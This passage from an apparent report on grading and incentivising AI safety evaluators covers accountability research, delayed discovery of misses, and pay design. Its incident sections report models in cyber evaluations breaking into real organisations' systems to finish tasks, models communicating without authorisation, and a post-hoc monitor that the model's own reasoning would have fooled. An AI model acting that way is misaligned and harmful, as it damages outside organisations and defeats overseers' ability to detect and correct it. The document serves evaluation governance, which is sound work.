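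A later study of nurses found the opposite. Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, surveyed 105 nurses in ten wards of an Israeli hospital after three shifts each. The nurses reported how complex their work had been, how much they had expected to have to explain their decisions (process) or their results (outcomes), and how much care they had left undone. Nurses who felt more accountable for process reported less missed care on complex shifts, while those who felt more accountable for outcomes reported less on simple shifts.

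The study covered real work, but it didn't assign nurses to different types of accountability, so it can't establish cause. It measured each type with a single question and relied on nurses to report their own omissions. Together, the two interactions with complexity explained only about 4% of the variation in missed care, and workload mattered more.

The studies may conflict because they measured different things. Most of the laboratory tasks measured accuracy, whereas Suliman and colleagues measured what people failed to do. Process accountability may be better at stopping people from skipping work than at making them more accurate. If so, it suits evaluation teams fairly well, because many of their worst mistakes are omissions. For example, Rivera didn't try a larger token budget, and Sato didn't try photographs.

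Neither the laboratory nor the hospital ward closely resembles an AI developer. Most laboratory participants were students who did unfamiliar tasks for about an hour and were often told the right answer after every attempt. Evaluators are specialists who work in teams for weeks, seldom learn whether they were right, and use methods that may be out of date within a year. Nurses, like evaluators, do important work under time pressure, but wards have established routines, and colleagues can often spot a missed dose the same day. The effect sizes from these studies are therefore a poor basis for setting evaluators' pay, and the studies are more useful for identifying what might go wrong with a scoring scheme.

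### Intelligence analysts as a closer comparison

Intelligence analysts have more in common with safety evaluators. They judge rare and severe events, often learn the answer years later or never, and report to people who may prefer a particular conclusion. Both misses and false alarms can also be politically disastrous for them. US agencies faced bitter criticism for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

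Tetlock and Mellers warn that pressure after a failure may only change which mistakes analysts make. Suppose an evaluator's evidence separates dangerous models from safe ones moderately well. Under a strict standard of proof, the evaluator catches 50% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones. After a scandal over a missed dangerous model, the evaluator relaxes the standard and catches 84% of the dangerous models, but wrongly flags half of the safe ones. Anyone counting only misses would see a large improvement, although the evaluator is no better at telling the models apart.

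Tetlock and Mellers therefore want managers to tell analysts how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. Otherwise, analysts have to guess and may inflate the probability of whatever would embarrass their employer most. At an AI developer, Osei decides that trade-off, so graders can mark Sato down for skewing a probability in either direction.

The same chapter gives a good reason to keep some outcome-based scoring even where outcomes are scarce. Process reviews can go wrong because managers suppress information or reviewers all think alike. A dissenter such as Ortega may get poor marks from colleagues who consider the objection far-fetched. If the developer also scores outcomes, Ortega may be vindicated when the August trial finds that novices did much better with Model X.

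Evaluators have a great advantage over intelligence analysts, who can't experiment on a foreign government's weapons programme. Evaluators can experiment on the model they are judging, for example by rerunning a test with more tokens or giving the model photographs, so graders can reasonably expect them to have tried the obvious experiments.

### When good practice goes out of date

The main objection to process-based scoring is that people learn to satisfy the rubric. Patil and colleagues point out that in most laboratory experiments, participants didn't know what the person judging them would consider a good method, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees usually do know, and the safest course for them is to follow accepted practice even when it is poor. Publishing a rubric might therefore remove the uncertainty that made process accountability work in the laboratory.

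Critics call the result "cosmetic compliance", and it is especially likely in a field that changes this fast. For example, a team might have sensibly adopted a budget of 2 million tokens when models gained little from more. If its rubric gave evaluators full marks for using that budget, they would have kept using it after longer runs began to reveal much greater ability, and every record would still have scored well even as the judgements got worse.

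Grading reasons instead of steps is part of the answer. The elicitation criterion above requires evidence that more effort had stopped helping, or a reason why attackers couldn't go further, rather than a set number of tokens. That requirement will still make sense as computing gets cheaper. Full marks should go to evaluators who have good reasons for what they did, whether or not they followed normal practice.

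Reasons are harder to grade than steps, though, and AI can now write plausible ones in seconds, so graders should question the evaluator in person about a sample of records. If Sato can't explain why photographs were unlikely to matter, a well-written paragraph about them should earn little credit.

The developer also needs to revise the rubric on a schedule, perhaps every six months, and sooner if a new kind of model or attack makes a criterion obsolete. Someone outside the evaluation team should approve the changes, because evaluators benefit from easier criteria. Graders should record which version of the rubric they used for each grade, so that nobody later marks down an old record for omitting a method that didn't yet exist.

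Finally, the developer can test the rubric against outcomes that do resolve. If records with higher grades don't have more accurate forecasts of test results or laboratory trials, the rubric is measuring the wrong things. A modest correlation of 0.3 between grades and accuracy would be two standard errors from zero after about 45 resolved judgements, which a team could collect within months by asking several questions a week that resolve quickly.

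The Good Judgment Project shows the limits of this check. It chose the activities in its process score because they correlated with accuracy, and forecasters who reported following its guidelines were more accurate in all three groups. Yet the group it scored on process was the least accurate. A rubric can contain sound advice and still be a poor substitute for scoring accuracy when accuracy can be observed quickly. The check also covers only the kinds of judgement that can later be compared with an outcome.

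### Combining the two scores

Few developers would want to rely on either score alone. One way to combine them is to give credit for results only when the process was good. Tetlock and Mellers describe such a system in banking, called risk-adjusted return on capital. Traders can earn a great deal by being right within the bank's risk limits, but they can lose their jobs for breaking those limits, even if they make money. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who skipped elicitation and happened to be right would get no credit for the result.

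The other way is to average the process and outcome scores, as the Good Judgment Project did. Its mixed group kept nearly all of the accuracy that came from outcome-based scoring and most of the persuasiveness that came from process-based scoring. Patil and colleagues warn that mixed schemes often fail because people pursue one goal and neglect the other, or spend so long trying to satisfy both that they can't decide. A fixed weighting also makes little sense for evaluators, since some of their judgements are proved right or wrong within weeks and others never are.

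The weight on outcomes should therefore depend on how many outcomes the developer will see and how soon. A simple rule is

outcome weight = n / (n + k),

where n is the number of an evaluator's judgements of one kind that resolve within the review period, and k is the number at which outcomes and process deserve equal weight. The process grade gets the remaining weight. To estimate n, multiply the judgements made per year by the share that resolve, and then by the length of the period minus the usual delay.

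A reasonable starting value for k is 40, roughly the point at which past accuracy became the best single predictor in the study by Himmelstein and colleagues. With a two-year review period, the weights might be as follows.

| Judgement | Made per year | Share that resolve | Usual delay | Outcomes in two years | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the next model will score on a test | 100 | All | 3 months | 175 | 81% |
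| Whether hired attackers will beat the safeguards | 24 | All | 3 months | 42 | 51% |
| Whether a laboratory trial will show a large effect | 6 | Half | 6 months | 4.5 | 10% |
| Whether the model will contribute to a catastrophe | 6 | Almost none | Years | About 0 | About 0% |

For rare events k should be higher, because it takes much longer to tell good evaluators from poor ones by outcomes. With k at 100, the weight for laboratory trials falls from 10% to 4%. The developer should count a set of judgements about similar models as fewer than its actual number. It should also fix the weights before any results arrive, as with the scoring formula.

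If Sato's judgement about Model X is the only one of its kind to resolve in the period and k is 40, the miss carries a weight of just over 2%, and Sato's overall mark depends almost entirely on the 7 out of 12. That is fair to Sato, but the developer may learn something from the miss about the rubric, which took off only one point for never showing the model a photograph.

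## Allowing for the delay between a decision and its harm

Hana Sato's mistake about Model X came to light within six months only because a government institute happened to run the right trial. Otherwise, the developer would have found it only after something went wrong, somebody noticed, and reviewers worked out whose judgement was at fault, and each of those steps can take months.

The time to failure runs from the decision until something happens that the judgement had ruled out. A safeguard that stops working counts as a failure even if nobody exploits it. The time to discovery runs from the failure until someone at the developer realizes it has happened. The time to a finding runs from discovery until reviewers can say which judgement was wrong and who made it.

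Tomás Rivera's cyber judgement shows how these delays add up. A criminal might first give Model X 50 million tokens in June. The victim might not trace the attack to Model X until October, and reviewers might need until December to establish that Rivera's test had stopped too early. If the developer scored Rivera in September, it would record the judgement as a success.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

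In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the company's August 2026 risk report. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and without logs none of this traffic reached the people who looked for misuse.

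The gap existed from the day the safeguard launched, so the time to failure was zero, but the time to discovery was eleven months. During those months, Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, whose rating for known weapons relied partly on the classifiers. The company later admitted it had not considered that misuse could occur on the feedback platforms. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

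The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap. In the same month, an outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

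Anthropic could investigate the larger gap because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes.

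In August Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", although it thought the gap very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It was right to do so. Anyone who counted only harm would have marked the February judgement as correct, but Anthropic had been lucky, because that judgement depended on a safeguard that was missing for 50,000 people. Anthropic also concluded that it probably had more gaps like this than it had thought. The new rating does not show whether the evaluators were at fault, which depends partly on whether anyone had told them about the flag.

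### Incidents that came to light when someone looked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the environment used for these tests. A misconfiguration had given it internet access it was not meant to have, and neither company knew.

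The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs before 23 July and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing them. If nobody had that job, any failure to review the logs came from a gap in the duties the developer assigned rather than from an employee's carelessness.

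Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had given part of the answer. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring, but that work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live and, for the rest, generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Samples often miss rare events. A random 5% sample would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of the six runs involved in the three incidents.

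In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Within a few weeks, the longest known delay between an incident and its discovery had risen from three months to about seven.

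Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been too willing to risk harm in order to finish a task. It regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

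A reviewer assigning fault in July would have looked mainly at the people who set up and checked the test environment. The later analysis also raised questions about the alignment evaluators, whose pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Even that analysis was not final, because Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

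### Estimating the misses that have not surfaced

Insurers deal with a similar delay every year. When a motor insurer closes its books in December, some drivers have had accidents that they have not yet reported. The insurer uses the timing of claims in earlier years to estimate what share of this year's claims it has received, then scales up the total. Actuaries call the missing claims "incurred but not reported".

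An AI developer can apply this to misses. Suppose the time from a decision to the discovery that it was wrong averages nine months and follows an exponential distribution, which means that a hidden miss has the same chance of surfacing in any month. The share that has surfaced after t months is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/9).

This gives 49% after six months and 74% after twelve.

Suppose Sato's and Rivera's conclusions about Model X were two of 20 judgements that the team made in early March. By the six-month review on 2 September, three have proved to be misses, including Sato's. Rivera's is also a miss, but the developer does not know that yet. The observed miss rate is therefore 15%. If only 49% of misses have surfaced, the best estimate of the total is 3 / 0.49, or about six, which is a rate of roughly 30%. About three of the 17 judgements that still look sound are probably wrong.

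The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from four to twelve. Still, a manager who assumed it was exactly three would almost certainly be too optimistic.

If no misses had surfaced after six months, dividing zero by the 49% expected to surface by then would still give zero, which would suggest that the team had missed nothing. Actuaries have a standard method for this problem, called Bornhuetter–Ferguson, which starts from the losses they expected before any claims arrived. If 10% of the team's past judgements turned out to be wrong, 20 new ones should include two misses. Even if none had surfaced after six months, the developer should still expect about one (2 × 51%) to surface later.

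The developer can also work out what silence means for one judgement. Suppose the institute had never run its trial. Sato had put a 5% probability on Model X being over the biological threshold. If it was over, the developer had a 51% chance of hearing nothing by September, and if it was not, the developer was certain to hear nothing. Sato's probability should therefore fall to

(0.05 × 0.51) / (0.05 × 0.51 + 0.95) = 2.6%.

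Luis Ortega's estimate should fall from 20% to about 11%. Six months without bad news is some evidence for Sato's view, but most of their disagreement remains.

| Months since the decision | Share of misses that have surfaced | Multiply known misses by | Sato's 5% after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 3.5 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 49% | 2.1 | 2.6% |
| 12 | 74% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 24 | 93% | 1.1 | 0.4% |

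The average delay of nine months is only an assumption, and a developer that replaces it with a figure from its own data will tend to get one that is too low, because the misses it knows about are disproportionately the ones that surfaced quickly. Anthropic would have made this error if it had estimated the delay at the end of July, when its oldest known incident was about three months old. Insurers avoid the problem by studying years far enough in the past that nearly all the claims have come in, but AI developers have few judgements that old.

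Some misses will also never surface. If only half of all misses ever do, Sato's probability should fall to 3.8% after six months instead of 2.6%, and it can never fall much below 2.6%, no matter how long passes without a miss surfacing.

The assumption of a steady chance each month is also doubtful. Three of Anthropic's incidents surfaced together because someone finally searched for them. Months in which nobody looked should therefore count for very little, and a developer should record how hard it searched as well as how long it waited. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) about Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably catch a dangerously misaligned model. The company had not noticed models breaking into real systems until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

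### Scoring before the answer is in

Managers cannot wait two years to tell Sato and Rivera how they are doing, so they can grade the process immediately and mark the outcome as provisional. At the September review, Rivera's manager would record the outcome as "no failure found after six months, one search of the logs" and would not count it as a success. Short-term forecasting questions can provide some outcomes sooner, and a developer can defer part of an evaluator's pay until more outcomes are known.

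Provisional scores are too high if they count every judgement as correct until a miss surfaces. Counting only the judgements that have resolved makes the scores too low, because a miss can surface at any time, while a sound clearance may never produce an event that confirms it. The simplest remedy is to compare judgements of the same age. Suppose one evaluator has four known misses among 20 judgements made two years ago, and another has two among 20 made three months ago. The second has half as many known misses, but based on the multipliers in the table, the first should end up with about four misses and the second with about seven.

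Comparing everyone's judgements six months after each was made, and again at twelve, avoids this distortion without anyone having to know the average delay. It works only if the developer searches equally hard for each person's misses. Otherwise, the evaluator whose models get the most outside attention will seem the worst.

### Dates and events that reopen a judgement

A judgement needs a review date because people tend to forget decisions that cause no trouble. One date is not enough because, if the nine-month average is right, a check at six months comes too early for half the misses. Adding checks at 12 and 24 months would raise the share caught from half to 93%, and these checks can be short if nothing has changed.

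Some events should reopen a judgement immediately.

| Event | What to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer discloses a failure | Judgements that assumed the same thing could not happen here | OpenAI's disclosure in July |
| A safeguard turns out to have been off | Every judgement that relied on it, including old ones | The contractor gap and the February rating |
| A new test gets a much higher score | Judgements about this model and others that had the old test | The institute's trial of Model X |
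| A stated limit no longer holds | Any conclusion that depended on the limit | Longer runs become cheap, or the product gains a new tool |
| An outside reviewer rejects the reasoning | The argument, even if its conclusion may be right | METR's review of Anthropic's February report |

The last kind of event requires no failure. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written with access to some non-public material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response, and promised a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions. An evaluator can learn a good deal from an exchange like this within three months, long before any harm could confirm or refute the rating.

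The owner of a judgement should have a short deadline to respond to a warning, such as the two weeks in Sato's record. To reopen the judgement, the owner adds a dated entry giving a new probability and the reasons for it. If they decide the warning does not matter, they should write down why in a sentence or two, because dismissed warnings are among the first things reviewers will want to see after a failure.

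### Warnings that arrive early

Near misses can shorten the time to discovery if somebody recognises them. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. The company disclosed its incident nearly two months later. Anthropic had a comparable problem with training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Automated monitors flagged some flawed ones, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. A developer could have a second person review a random sample of dismissed flags every month.

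A near miss can also be falsely reassuring. In July, Anthropic took some comfort that its most recent model had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. The company later reran the model from points in the same transcript, and the model continued in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Evaluators should do such reruns before they count a near miss in a model's favour, since rerunning a model is easier than waiting for another incident.

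Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An absence of alerts is therefore weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than it appears, particularly if the model's own account influences the monitor's conclusion.

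External retests reveal failures sooner, because testers can provoke them before an attacker does. Anthropic says that testing by government institutes in the United States and Britain materially improved the security of its systems. thezvi read the August report as evidence that Britain's AISI was much better at finding new ways past the safeguards than Anthropic's other methods. If Rivera's developer had sent Model X to an outside tester with a budget of 50 million tokens, it could have learned of the miss within weeks.

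### Records that outlast the people

Suppose evaluators stay an average of two years after making a judgement, with the same chance of leaving each month. If misses take an average of nine months to surface, the evaluator will already have left in 27% of cases. This is another reason for each judgement to have a named owner who passes it on and a written record that a stranger can follow.

The developer also has to keep the evidence long enough. With the same nine-month average, 7% of misses take more than two years to surface and 1% take more than about three and a half. The EU Code requires signatories to keep technical documentation for ten years, which would cover nearly all of them. Keeping the raw transcripts matters as much as keeping the conclusions. Anthropic could check 133 million exchanges that the faulty flag had kept out of its review systems only because it still had the transcripts.

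Most evaluation transcripts contain no customer data, so a developer has little reason to delete them early. Keeping customers' conversations for years, by contrast, would raise serious privacy concerns. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic finished an internal report by April 2026 on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

### The intervals now in force

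Anthropic has to look back as well as forward in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It must describe any notable cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report, and explain how these cases affected the level of risk. If it decided between reports to use certain models internally, it must also discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given new information. The policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to reassess its old ratings, though the company did so in August.

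OpenAI checks its model reports every six months, the same interval as in the EU Code. It checks each model separately, whereas Anthropic covers its models together in one report. Separate checks make it harder to overlook a single old judgement, while a joint report is better suited to finding a fault that affects many models, such as the contractor gap.

Reporting at fixed intervals adds its own delay. If failures surface at random and the developer reports every six months, a failure goes unreported for three months on average. Anthropic found the contractor gap in April and published its revised rating in mid-August. More frequent reviews would shorten this delay, but they can make evaluators rush. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months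 so that evaluators would not have to rush. It is probably better to keep a six-month interval for full reviews and let urgent events reopen a judgement at any time.

### When the next model has already replaced this one

Much of this effort might seem wasted if developers replace their models before the judgements mature. A developer that releases two models a year will have launched two successors to Model X by the time 74% of its misses have surfaced. Learning then that Sato underestimated Model X may not change any decision about the model, and the score could penalise Sato for methods the team has since abandoned. For a similar reason, Anthropic at first investigated its January incident less deeply than the others. The incident involved an early version of an older model, trained on a quite different mix of tasks.

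Some lessons do go out of date. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of its most worrying incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The older model's behavior did not accurately predict theirs. A particular score or weakness in a safeguard can become irrelevant just as quickly.

But faults in how a developer works can last through many models. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and all happened in evaluations that the same partner had built. The contractor gap remained open through nearly a year of releases. thezvi also quotes Anthropic's admission that a misconfigured filter had let unwanted material into its training data for several model generations without anyone noticing.

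A late discovery can improve the next judgement. Anthropic, for example, built a simulation from its old incident and now uses it in its tests before release. A developer should therefore keep a judgement open to review while anyone still uses the model, or while the team still relies on the methods and safeguards behind it. Model X may be out of use within a year, but if Sato's team still tests without photographs, the evidence on the next model will have the same gap.

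## Pay, pressure and protection for evaluators

An evaluator who suspects that something like the missing photographs matters has to decide whether to speak up. A warning that delays a launch annoys colleagues within days, but an evaluator who misses a danger may never suffer for it. Even a conscientious evaluator may therefore stay quiet about risks large enough to alarm the public, unless the developer changes the consequences of speaking up and staying quiet.

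### When a warning pays

Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs the public 99 times as much as a false alarm. If the probability of danger is p, silence has an expected cost of 99p and a warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. The public gains from a warning when

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1%.

The evaluator's own sums look different. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone will trace a miss to the evaluator, and that the blame would then cost them ten times what a false alarm does. Silence now has an expected cost of only 0.2 × 10p, or 2p, so the evaluator gains from a warning when

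2p > 1 − p, or p > 33%.

The developer's long-term interest probably lies somewhere between the two, because the company bears more of the damage than its employee does, but not most of the harm to strangers. Lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators might make a miss 24 times as costly to the company as a false alarm, in which case it should want to hear about any risk above 4%.

Hana Sato put the chance that Model X crosses the biological threshold at 5%, and Luis Ortega put it at 20%. The public and the company would want a warning at either figure, but neither Sato nor Ortega would personally gain by giving one. Sato could avoid giving a warning simply by writing "low" instead of "5%".

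A developer can change the evaluator's threshold in several ways.

| Change | Evaluator gains by warning above |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The penalty for a traced miss is five times as large | 9% |
| Reviewers trace every miss | 9% |
| A false alarm costs the evaluator a tenth as much | 5% |
| Reviewers trace every miss, and a false alarm costs a tenth as much | 1% |

Harsher punishment is the least practical of these. To bring the threshold down to 1% by punishment alone, the penalty for a traced miss would have to be 495 times the penalty for a false alarm, and few competent people would take a job on those terms. Reducing the penalty for false alarms and making misses easier to trace achieves the same threshold without raising the penalty for a miss. False alarms should still have some consequence, even if only an awkward conversation with a reviewer, because an evaluator who faces none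 does best to warn about every model.

The figures are invented, and most evaluators care about more than their own careers. But to follow their conscience here, they have to act against their incentives, and they will do that less reliably when the evidence is ambiguous and a launch is two days away.

### Why a flat salary is often the best start

Paying evaluators for good work can backfire, as it can in any job with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A worker with limited time and attention will divide them between two tasks only if an extra hour on each brings the same reward. If the employer pays for one task and can't measure the other, the extra hour always goes to the task that pays. When the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker is willing to do some of it without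 a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary. The paper's example is a teacher who is paid by pupils' test scores and stops teaching anything the tests leave out.

Much of an evaluator's most valuable work is hard to count. A developer can easily count tests completed, reports delivered on time and ways found past a safeguard, but it can't easily measure the value of an afternoon Tomás Rivera spends considering whether a criminal would pay for a longer run. If Rivera earns a bonus for each finished report, he will cut back on that kind of thinking first.

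The argument also applies to forecasting scores. A large bonus for accurately forecasting next month's test results would draw Rivera's effort away from thinking well about catastrophe, which mostly can't be measured. A prize for the best forecaster also removes a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose two evaluators both believe an event has a 5% chance, and only the one with the better score gets the bonus. If one reports 5%, the other can report 0% and win 95% of the time. Developers can use forecasting scores to decide who needs training or whose forecasts to trust, but should attach little money to them.

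Holmström and Milgrom also suggested designing jobs around what the employer can measure. Priya Nair, who runs the tests, could reasonably have targets for accuracy and reproducibility. Rivera, who draws the conclusions, should have a salary that doesn't depend on how many models the team clears or how quickly.

### How other kinds of pay can misfire

Separating evaluators' pay from release dates is the easiest reform and removes the most direct conflict of interest. It does little if an evaluator's manager still earns a launch bonus, because that manager sets the evaluator's workload and writes their appraisal. A company-wide revenue bonus can have the same effect as a launch bonus in a year when most revenue depends on one model.

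Company shares are a bigger problem because they can be worth far more than any bonus. Suppose Sato owns shares worth $2 million and expects another month of testing to reduce their value by 1%, or $20,000. Sato thinks there is a 5% chance that Model X is dangerous. If it is, there might be a 10% chance of an incident that halves the share price. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25% of the holding, which is $5,000. Sato therefore has a financial incentive to favour releasing the model now, even though a disaster would reduce the value of the shares. Shares make employees care about the company's future, but the share price reflects only the harm that the company would have to pay for.

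Shares can also be used to silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released former staff from them. A developer could give evaluators more cash and fewer shares, or let them sell on a fixed schedule that they can't alter when they learn something about a new model. Evaluators paid entirely in cash may be hard to recruit when other researchers at the company are becoming rich from their shares.

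Deferring a bonus gives a developer time to find out what an evaluator missed before it settles the amount. Two years would probably be long enough for most misses that ever surface. Clawback lets an employer recover money it has already paid. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. California limits employers' ability to take back wages, so a developer there would probably find it easier to withhold a bonus than to recover one.

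Evaluators are often best placed to discover their own mistakes, and deferred pay can discourage them from looking. If a finding that the token cap was too low would cost Rivera $100,000, Rivera has a strong reason not to run the longer test. Evaluators should lose deferred pay for concealment, invented results and knowing breaches of the rules, but not for honest mistakes. An evaluator who promptly reports their own error should keep the money. The same terms should apply to Daniel Osei, the chief executive, who decided to release the model and whose bonus is presumably larger. Reviewers should examine Osei's reasoning as well as the result, since Pitesa and Thau found that this kind of scrutiny curbs selfish choices.

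Paying evaluators for each problem they find gives them a financial reason to report problems, but it can distort what they look for. If every way past a safeguard earned $5,000, an evaluator could earn far more by collecting forty variations on one trick than by spending a month on a threat that turned out to be harmless. Careful work that correctly cleared a model would earn nothing. Such bounties suit outside hackers, who can choose their targets and don't have to reach a conclusion about the whole model. For the internal team, a modest award for an important discovery, decided by someone outside the product line, would do less damage than a fixed payment per problem.

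### Promotion and time

Promotion can matter more than pay in a fast-growing company. If research managers decide who advances, an evaluator who has delayed three of their launches may worry about being passed over. A panel from outside the product line, including the head of internal audit or a member of the board's safety committee, can make those decisions instead.

The panel will know less about the work than the research managers do, however, and may reward whoever writes the most polished records. Reading the test logs as well as the records, as graders do, would help. The panel also can't help evaluators who hope to move into research, as many people with their skills do, because they will still need research managers to want them. That problem may have no full solution, and it is harder at a company that has put its safety teams under a head of research, as OpenAI did in July.

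Protected time makes it easier for evaluators to give a warning, because an evaluator with a guaranteed ten days doesn't have to ask for them. Testing that is too hurried or too loosely checked can omit important steps. Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the resulting risk of badly underestimating its models was low, and began tracking such gaps systematically.

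Managers can undermine a guarantee of ten days for testing by counting from the day they hand over an unfinished version of the model. The ten days should begin when evaluators have the final version and working tools. The guarantee can also become a limit, so that the team stops on the tenth day even if the model's score is still rising. Evaluators should be able to extend the period once without permission from anyone in research, and should give their reasons in the decision record.

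### Changing who pays the inspector

The best experimental evidence on inspectors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants.

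About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in their smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come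 from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most. Their operators had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

An AI evaluation team has the same basic problem as the old system, because the company that wants a favourable finding chooses and pays the people who make it. Surprise rechecks would transfer well to AI evaluation. A developer could have a second team, paid from a separate budget, repeat a random quarter of clearances with more elicitation. If the rechecks always exposed misses, the chance of tracing a miss would rise from 20% to 40%, and the evaluator's warning threshold would fall from 33% to 20%.

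Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had a pool of independent auditors who could visit any plant, whereas evaluators are employees who know one company's models and secrets. A developer could still randomly assign its evaluators to models, or let an outside body choose the external reviewers. Because the trial introduced its main changes together, its results don't show how much rechecks would achieve alone.

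The comparison with factory audits is weakest when it comes to checking the findings. A second engineer can repeat a reading from the same chimney, but no instrument can measure residual risk. Rechecks would have caught Rivera's token cap, but they would do much less to test a judgement about whether anyone will carry out an attack. Another difference is that the factories cleaned up because a regulator with legal powers read the reports, while an evaluator's honest report goes first to the chief executive, who may accept the risk.

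### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Boeing is a closer comparison because the inspectors worked for the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives obtained an internal survey of these employees that Boeing had conducted in November 2016, while the MAX was being certified. According to the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

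In the survey, nearly a third of the people the government relied on for independent judgement worried about the consequences if they reported pressure. The company knew this about two years before the first crash. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes, and some of the pressure may have been ordinary impatience.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer picks for this work. Supervisors who harass or threaten them to influence their decisions can face civil penalties. The act also bars the FAA from giving its own staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, and it created an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers such as Boeing.

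When that panel reported in February 2024, after three years of reform, it found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for interference. Managers could still retaliate less openly, however, particularly through decisions about salaries and the order in which employees would be furloughed.

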